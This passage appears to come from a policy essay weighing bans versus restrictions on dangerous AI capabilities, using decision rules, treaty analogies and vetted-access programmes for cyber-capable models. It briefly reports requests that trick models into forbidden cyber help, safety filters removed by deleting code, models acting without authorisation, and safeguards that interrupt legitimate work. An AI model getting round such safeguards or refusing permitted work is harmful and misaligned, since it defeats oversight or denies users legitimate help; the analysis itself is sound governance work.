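The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the regulator allows the capability, the worst outcome is a billion deaths. If the regulator bans it, the worst outcome is 100,000 deaths a year that the capability would have prevented. A regulator following maximin would therefore ban it, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, because the rule ignores probabilities.

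This makes maximin a poor general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore proposed using it only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, except very insecurely.
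2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

A billion deaths is unacceptable, and an engineered pandemic is a credible threat. But a regulator who trusts the figure of 1 in 10,000 knows the probability, and most people care about saving 90,000 lives a year. Gardiner's version of maximin therefore doesn't apply to this capability. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Anyone who thinks this about a billion deaths could apply maximin once the probability became uncertain, but would then have to give up almost any benefit to avoid a remote chance of disaster.

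The conditions better fit a narrower capability, such as writing detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious. Nobody knows how likely an attack is, and maximin is reasonable there because hardly any patients or doctors would lose much if a model stopped writing those instructions.

Some defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret, which compares each choice with the one that would have turned out best. This rule gives some weight to forgone benefits, but it would still lead a regulator to ban the capability in our example. Allowing it could lead to a billion deaths that a ban would have prevented, while banning it could lead to at most 100,000 deaths a year that the capability would have prevented. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture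 them better.

### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle but makes an exception for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but much later benefits. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than ordinary risk, meaning they cannot assign probabilities at all.

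The principle doesn't specify how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves, so a regulator has to decide. Counting every catastrophic death twice, for example, would lower the break-even point for our capability from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 22,000. The doubling is arbitrary, but giving catastrophes extra weight is like buying insurance, which people do even though they expect to lose money on average. Regulators who follow the principle should also take precautions, though these need not include a ban.

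How long a regulator should give catastrophe extra weight depends on the reason for doing so. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes aversion to ambiguity, which is pessimism about unknown probabilities, from risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes more attention whether or not the probabilities are known. The extra weight should shrink as evidence about the probability improves if the regulator's reason is aversion to ambiguity, but not if it is risk avoidance.

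### When the estimate is a range

A regulator would rarely have an estimate as exact as 1 in 10,000. Suppose experts can only place the yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000.

| Yearly chance | Expected deaths | Expected value | HSE limit, literal | HSE limit, scaled | Maximin without Gardiner's conditions | Sunstein, deaths counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
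| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Permit | Permit | Forbid | Forbid | Permit, with precautions |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 | Permit | Permit | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid, unless precautions lower the risk |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | Forbid | Permit | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid, unless precautions lower the risk |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid, unless precautions lower the risk |

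Only maximin and the scaled limit give the same result throughout. Regulators should not count this consistency as a strength, because it comes from forbidding almost anything that could kill a billion people.

A regulator can still use expected value when the probability is known only as a range, but the decision depends on how the regulator averages. Suppose each order of magnitude between one in a million and 1 in 1,000 is equally likely. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 32,000, and at that probability the regulator would permit the capability. The average probability is about 1 in 6,900, because the pessimistic end contributes most of the expected deaths, and at that probability the regulator would forbid it. The average is the correct figure for this rule, even though there is a 65% chance that the true probability is low enough to permit the capability.

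This also shows what research on the risk is worth. A regulator that learned the true odds would permit the capability if they were favourable and ban it otherwise. On these numbers, that would save about 46,000 expected lives a year compared with a permanent ban. Sunstein's later article, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, grants that maximin is tempting when probabilities are unknown, as they may be for AI. But a regulator that adopts maximin has no reason to find out the true odds.

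### Counting the benefits properly

Claimed benefits should be examined as closely as claimed harms. If older software would have saved 70,000 of the 90,000 people anyway, a ban would lead to only 20,000 more deaths a year, and the break-even point falls from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 50,000. A developer who credits AI with saving all 90,000 makes the same mistake as a critic who blames it for every cyberattack, because both ignore what would have happened without AI.

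Defensive uses can change whether a capability should be banned. Suppose the system's vaccines would also remove a separate 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people. That would save another 50,000 lives a year on average, so the capability would now pass an expected-value test at a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. Maximin no longer gives a clear answer, because a billion people could die whether or not the regulator allows the capability. In cybersecurity, finding a flaw helps defenders only once somebody installs the fix, so counting the flaws AI finds overstates the benefit.

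Delay prevents the capability from saving lives, but it also postpones the danger. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000, our capability saves 90,000 people a year and kills 50,000 in expectation, so each year of delay loses a net 40,000 lives. If people would use the system until a fixed date twenty years away, launching now saves a net 800,000 lives in expectation. Waiting two years for better safeguards would save more than that if the safeguards cut the yearly risk by at least 9%.

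### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises growth in consumption to 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States for the past 150 years, but also carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI as long as

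δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, another year costs 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so continuing is worthwhile. If δ is 2%, it costs 12%, so society should stop at once.

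As people get richer, v rises, and they have more to lose. At a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The higher γ is, the less a second car adds to a person's welfare compared with the first. Jones built a second model in which the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption, and calculated the highest risk worth taking.

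| γ | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Total extinction risk over those years | Highest one-off risk worth taking for 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-off model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable one-off risk only to 7.1%, because welfare then has an upper limit. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, has a much larger effect because extra years of life do not lose value in this model the way extra consumption does. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it if AI halves the death rate. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and a discount rate close to zero, the acceptable risk is 3.1% in the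 first case and 91% in the second.

These percentages are for AI as a whole and assume enormous benefits. For a single capability, the condition above implies, as a rough guide, that a permanent 1% rise in everyone's consumption would justify an extinction risk of at most 1% ÷ 6, or about 1 in 600. This limit is surprisingly permissive, since ten capabilities at this limit would together carry a risk of about 1 in 60.

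Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up" and says the paper doesn't settle whether to shut AI down. His planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since both give each person a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The model also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *The AI Dilemma*, but a coding error affected the results. With the error corrected, some pauses are worthwhile in the model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

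### Bostrom's case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 more years. Launching at once raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

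(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result relies on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If there were a 1% chance of 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, it would be about 25%.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. In his later models, safety research lowers the risk over time, and the best delay is typically a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting the future lengthens the delay in most cases, as does caution about gambling with one's life, while a much better quality of life after the launch shortens it. He expects safety research to move fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so for many parameter settings his models favour developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests,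 the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush. He finds the position "abhorrent", although he is 58 and so has something to gain from speed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper expects people to use it as vague support for acceleration, even though it assumes away most moral and practical problems. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't imply particular policies, and it leaves out the effects on future generations, which could outweigh everything in it.

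For a regulator, the paper is most useful as evidence that delay harms people, mostly the old or ill. But it is about superintelligence as a whole rather than specific capabilities. Banning AI from giving detailed help with making pathogens would hardly delay a cure for heart disease, but banning it from all advanced biological research might.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Expected value is a poor guide when the numbers are very large. Suppose a regulator counts 10^16 future people. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then means a loss of ten million expected lives, more than our vaccine system could save in a century. Anyone could get a useful technology banned by describing a way it might cause extinction, even if the chance of that happening were only one in a billion.

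Philosophers usually require a threat to be plausible before it counts. Hopster lists several versions of this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner's insistence on realistic outcomes and a *de minimis* rule for disregarding negligible risks. A numerical cut-off is simple, but it lets small risks accumulate, as a separate allowance for each release does. If regulators ignored every risk below one in a million, 10,000 models could together create a risk of about 1%, so the cut-off should apply to their total. It is also sensible to ask for a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen, as Breakthrough Journal does.

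### Danger on both sides

A ban can also cause a catastrophe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong forms of precaution lead "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who had to prevent every possible harm would have to both ban our vaccine system, in case it enabled an attack, and allow it, in case a natural pandemic came first. Bostrom adds that a pause on AI might drive the work underground, shift it to the military or require controls that make the future more totalitarian.

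This is a good objection to rules that consider the dangers of only one choice, but not to a rule that compares the dangers of all of them. Some of those dangers are easier to undo than others. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein recommends accepting some loss now to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later, but warns that every choice can carry irreversible harms. A one-year ban on our system would keep that option open, because the regulator can lift a ban but cannot recall a model once the developer has published its weights. Deaths that the system would have prevented during that year are also irreversible, so the ban is worthwhile only if the regulator expects to learn something from the delay.

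### Who bears the risk

A total can look favourable even when one group gets the benefits and another faces the danger. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a guide for the process industries, makes this point about chemical plants, and it applies equally to AI. If our system's 100,000 beneficiaries were patients in rich countries and the attack would mostly kill people in countries with weak hospitals, the total would be the same.

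HSE gives every individual a right to a certain level of protection before anyone counts benefits. That works for a factory and its neighbours, but it works less well for a surveillance system, where the government gains control, most citizens may gain some safety, and the government's opponents lose their freedom without anybody dying.

Considering who would lose does not always favour caution. Jones finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble on growth, because extra consumption matters more to them. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But neither group can take the gamble alone, and the people who decide may have different interests. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger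 gambles than humanity should.

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is weak, the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

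For our capability, the same evidence leads to opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that the risk is above the break-even point of 1 in 11,000, it can't, because the true figure might be one in a million, and the capability goes ahead. If the developer must prove that the risk is below that point, it can't do that either, because the figure might be 1 in 1,000, and the ban stands.

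In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) argues that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. He criticises voluntary company policies that let development continue until auditors find a dangerous capability, because waiting for proof of danger is self-defeating if the danger is extinction. Developers also know their systems best and can pay for the tests. If they don't have to prove safety, they may avoid testing, since the results could only count against them. Requiring proof would make them test, but would also give them a reason to choose easy tests.

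The opposing argument is that nobody can prove a catastrophe will never happen. A developer would need about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Requiring that kind of proof therefore amounts to a ban. It also favours large companies, which can fund years of safety work that a university cannot.

Who carries the burden of proof therefore matters less than how much proof is required. HSE tells assessors not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, though it accepts that a persistent lack after thorough efforts to find it may suggest there is none. A workable rule would first require the regulator to identify a credible route from the capability to a catastrophe, which would exclude invented threats. The developer would then have to test each step of that route and show that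 the system adds little to the danger. The regulator could already identify such a route for AI help with pathogens. The developer of a surveillance system may be a security ministry, which would need to make its case to a separate body.

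## Choosing between a ban and a restriction

Two capabilities that threaten equally bad outcomes can still need different rules, because a developer may be able to block the harmful use of one without affecting anybody else, while the other helps criminals and engineers in the same way. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to start sorting such cases. It divides misuse into a three-stage "Misuse Chain", in which somebody obtains the capability, causes harm with it, and then faces a response from victims and the authorities. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, a developer can train a model to refuse to write them, a mail provider can filter them out, or the police can arrest the sender.

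Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the later stages, because people know more by then. A question about the best way to hack a particular network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the developer often can't tell which. Once someone has broken in without permission, there is much less doubt about which they are.

However, the later stages sometimes fail. Hardly anything stops a nuclear missile in flight, and threatening to retaliate could make a war worse, so governments try to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons at all. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability: misuse would do especially great harm, measures at the later stages achieve little on their own, and the restriction doesn't affect most legitimate use.

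### Comparing a filter with a ban

Anderljung and Hazell combine these considerations in a formula:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuse that a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate use it catches by mistake, multiplied by the ratio of its effect on misuse to its effect on legitimate use. (Anderljung and Hazell invert this ratio in their prose, but only their equation gives sensible results.) If the Value Ratio multiplied by the Targetedness Ratio is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

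Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's legitimate uses are worth five times the harm from its misuse, which is a Value Ratio of 0.2. A filter that blocks 90% of misuse and 3% of legitimate use has a Targetedness Ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 6, which is above 1, so the filter is worthwhile. A ban blocks all misuse and all legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is always 1 and the product is 0.2. By this formula, a ban makes sense only for a capability that does more harm than good.

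Even then, a filter may be better than a ban. This filter leaves a tenth of the harm and 97% of the benefit, so a ban is better only if the original harm was more than 9.7 times the benefit. If the filter caught only half the misuse, that threshold would drop to about 1.9 times. A regulator therefore can't judge the case for a ban without knowing how well the safeguards work. These calculations should count only the harm that the capability adds.

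The formula treats every misuse as average, which is a weakness when the concern is catastrophe. Someone who wants to make a pandemic virus will probably try harder than a typical misuser. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers look for patterns across a user's requests, which would help because an attacker might lose the account after the first few failures.

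### Six questions that sort capabilities

Regulators will rarely have good enough numbers to use the formula. Six questions cover most of the same factors, as well as irreversibility and detection, which the formula leaves out.

| Question | Answer that favours a ban | Answer that favours a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rule separate the harmful use from the beneficial one? | The harmful use is narrow and distinct, so a ban on it costs little | The same help serves both, so the rule has to consider who is asking |
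| Are there substitutes for the benefit? | Safer methods provide most of it | Nothing else provides it |
| Does the capability help defenders as much as attackers? | Attackers gain far more | Defenders gain at least as much, especially if they get it first |
| Would one failure be irreversible? | One success by an attacker could do permanent damage | Society could recover and tighten the rule |
| Can anyone detect violations? | Inspectors can find them | Violators can hide, so the rule should control something visible, such as access |
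| Do measures further down the chain suffice? | They come too late or depend on the abuser | Repairs, vaccines or police work prevent most of the harm |

The criteria will often conflict, and a regulator shouldn't simply count how many favour a ban. Irreversibility, the balance between attack and defence, and the strength of later measures determine how much benefit is worth giving up for safety. Separability, substitutes and detection determine how much benefit a ban would sacrifice and whether it would work. A capability could threaten permanent harm and still be a poor candidate for a ban if violators could hide easily and only honest users would obey.

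Pathogens and cyberattacks differ most in how well people can defend against them. A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks of learning about it, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that defenders could eventually become invulnerable if it is possible to write code without flaws. Protecting people from a new virus takes longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and an attacker could choose a different virus next time.

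### Chemical weapons: a ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons made from substances that industry needs. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as manufacturing or medicine, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A water company may own tonnes of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with it breaks the treaty.

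Inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty also ranks the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, and each country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some peaceful uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors use the schedules to decide which factories to visit and how closely to check them.

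The general rule, which bans chemicals by purpose, covers what the schedules miss. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which no schedule listed. The general rule already made it illegal, and the treaty's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year. The treaty showed a more serious weakness in Syria, which joined in 2013 and whose forces went on to drop chlorine on towns. Chlorine is too common for inspectors to track, and the treaty could not stop a government prepared to ignore it.

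Regulators could rank AI capabilities by danger and peaceful use, as they do chemicals, but they could not inspect them the same way. Inspectors can check whether the amount of a chemical fits the use its owner claims. This check doesn't work for a model, because one copy can serve both a hospital and an attacker on the same day, and another copy costs almost nothing. A single model may also have capabilities from every level of the ranking.

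Anderljung and Hazell also point out that the export controls connected with the treaty mostly restrict chemicals and their ingredients, and do much less to restrict information about how to make them, which is what a chatbot provides. For toxins, they think that measures outside AI, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders, probably matter more than limits on models. A regulator who can make such screening work has less need to restrict the model.

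### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines its ban by purpose. It forbids countries to develop or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no schedules of banned agents, so it covers organisms that nobody had imagined when diplomats wrote it, including any that AI might help to design. The treaty has 189 members, and no government now admits to having a biological weapons programme.

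The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme for two decades, employing tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as smallpox, anthrax and plague. President Yeltsin confirmed this only in 1992. Inspectors might have struggled to detect the programme anyway, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats.

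AI is more like biology than chemistry here, because a data centre that runs a model for drug research looks the same from outside as one that runs it for a weapons programme. An international ban on a use of AI would therefore be hard to trust without inspections. A domestic ban is easier to enforce, because a regulator can order developers on its own territory to keep and hand over records of what their models do.

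### Blinding lasers: a ban on one design

In 1995 governments adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and jam sensors, even though these can blind someone by accident. They gave up little because they had other ways to disable an enemy, and the ban came before any army had deployed blinding lasers in large numbers. Armies have not used blinding lasers on any scale since.

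The narrow wording also leaves a gap for dazzlers, lasers that blind people temporarily but can permanently harm eyesight at close range. They remain legal as long as their makers did not design them to cause permanent damage.

A ban of this kind suits some AI systems. Anderljung and Hazell argue that certain capabilities should not exist, citing DeepNude, an application that removed clothes from people in photographs. A legislature could similarly ban models built specifically to make viruses more contagious. Vaccine researchers would lose little if the ban exempted a few defensive laboratories.

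The comparison with lasers fails because dangerous AI capabilities often appear without anyone designing them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview as a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software, so a ban on models designed for hacking would not have covered the model.

People can also change a model's purpose easily. According to Anderljung and Hazell, researchers swapped a 1 and a 0 in the settings of a drug-discovery system to make it design toxins. They had built the system from public data and software, and they ran the altered version on a 2015 MacBook. A rule on design would have allowed the system until the swap, which an inspector would probably not have seen.

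### Dual-use research: from a list to outcomes

US rules on dual-use research of concern, meaning biological research that others could easily misuse, come closer to a rule on capabilities. Jackson and colleagues consider this framework the most technically mature attempt to govern such capabilities with thresholds. The 2012 version covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that combined a listed agent with a listed experiment needed extra review. The rule was easy to follow because a biologist could check in minutes whether it applied. But the list contained no coronavirus, so a project to make one more contagious would not have needed the extra review.

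The government broadened the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. The White House approved the replacement more than fourteen months later, on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy replaces a mainly list-based rule with a risk-based one. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. The term covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed outcomes. Borderline projects can still receive funding after a review that includes an independent body. Institutions that break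 the rules can lose federal support for up to five years.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the case-by-case review of borderline projects because no list could cover everything that research might produce. He also notes that the prohibition extends to mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. But case-by-case review makes it less certain which projects are allowed. Institutions must now check all their life-science research, including work nobody suspects of being dangerous, and reasonable reviewers will disagree about what counts as serious harm to society.

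An AI regulator could reuse the list of outcomes by having evaluators test whether a model helps people achieve any of them, whatever the pathogen. The enforcement would be harder to copy because the policy works through federal grants. It largely excludes companies that take no federal money, and most leading AI developers do not depend on research grants. Biologists also describe an experiment before they begin, whereas an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

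The policy mostly does not restrict AI. Wain-Hobson reads it as allowing purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, and as applying once the work results in a dangerous organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will have a group of agencies monitor the combination of AI and biology. This approach makes sense as long as laboratory work remains the main obstacle for an attacker. If AI lowers that obstacle, a rule that takes effect when somebody makes the organism may come too late.

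### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because, it said, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

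In June Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in sectors such as power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not describe. Selecting members by the harm an attack could cause is a sensible test of who needs the model, but it favours large institutions over the small teams that maintain much of the world's free software.

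Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

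Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. The figures come from the company that sells the model, but outside checking makes them more credible than an unchecked count.

Repairs were much slower. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers, only 75 had been patched by late May. Anthropic may have missed some patches, and it expected more soon because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several overloaded maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster largely because they were fixing their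 own code. Many defenders therefore lacked people to make repairs, and access to the strongest model would not have solved that problem.

Neither announcement includes an estimate of how many attacks the programme prevented, which is the result a regulator would most want to know. The benefit is also temporary. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so limited access only gave defenders a head start. Its value depends on how many flaws they repair before it ends.

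It was also hard for outsiders to tell when the restriction should end. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. Anthropic may already have been close to finishing them on 2 June, but a licensing authority would have wanted to see what had changed.

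Fable 5.2, the latest public version, and Mythos 5.2, the latest restricted one, share one underlying model, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks and the restricted one 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore hardly affected ordinary science on this test, but this is a small piece of evidence, and the test does not measure how well they stop an attacker.

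### GPT-6 Astra and its tiers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but withheld the model's full hacking abilities, after concluding that they had reached the "Critical" level on its own scale. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version can review code and write patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw. Defenders also write these to show that a flaw is real and that a patch has fixed it.

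A small group of testers received the full capabilities first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI would not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose them well.

OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions, including identity checks, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and signed legal statements. From September, individual members also had to log in with hardware security keys, which makes it harder for a criminal to use a stolen account.

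The programme has two tiers, which differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, on advanced requests such as chaining several exploits. The public version completed 1.5% of them, and the version available in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, completed 2.0%. A specialised version in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue members get more help than the public with everyday defensive work, but barely more with the most dangerous tasks. A regulator who requires "vetted access" should therefore specify what each group of users can do, because that is hard to infer from the label alone.

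Astra's safeguards are better than GPT-5.6's but still imperfect. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber help, up from 59%. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, meant to catch what the model doesn't refuse. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

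In November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had strengthened the browser with several earlier AI models. Better models are evidently still finding flaws that earlier ones missed, so a single head start for defenders does not make software safe for good. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying another outlet, reports that the software's owners had patched all the flaws, but Help Net Security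 mentions fixes for many of those in Firefox.

The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This complaint is strongest when downloadable models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones. When they are far behind, the restriction keeps a real advantage from attackers, and the better response is to vet more defenders faster.

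Vetting users doesn't stop a model from acting without authorisation. OpenAI treats such action as a separate route to serious harm, which can arise inside the company before any customer has access. Developers that limit access therefore also need controls on how they themselves train and use the model.

### What downloadable weights rule out

All the controls in these programmes run on servers that the developer or its partners manage. The developer checks who is asking, blocks some requests, keeps a log and closes the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can't do any of this once somebody downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

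Publication may also exempt a model from existing export controls. CFG notes that both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's export regulation exclude software that is "generally available to the public". Legislators wrote that exception for ordinary programs, but a developer could use it to escape the controls by publishing a dangerous model.

Removing dangerous material from the training data can limit misuse even after a model is downloaded, because the model never learns the material. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this with sexual images. It should work best for specialised knowledge, such as laboratory methods for particular viruses. It is much less promising for cyberattack, because the ability to find software flaws comes from ordinary skill with code. Users may also be able to train the missing ability back in.

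If a model still has a dangerous capability, the regulator must either forbid downloads before publication or accept that anyone with suitable computers will have the capability permanently. A ban on downloads keeps independent researchers from examining the model closely and makes small organisations depend on a few companies. Those companies gain power, which matters to a regulator worried about coups. These harms are a good reason to forbid downloads only where tests show that the model would add serious harm beyond what existing downloadable models make possible.

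Some restrictions can be temporary. If defenders use a model to repair most of the software flaws it can find, publishing it later does less damage, although old devices that nobody updates will remain exposed. A regulator could therefore review a limit on cyber capabilities every few months. Time alone helps much less with pathogens, so that limit should stay until vaccines, screening of DNA orders or other defences have improved enough to contain an attack.

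### Where the three capabilities belong

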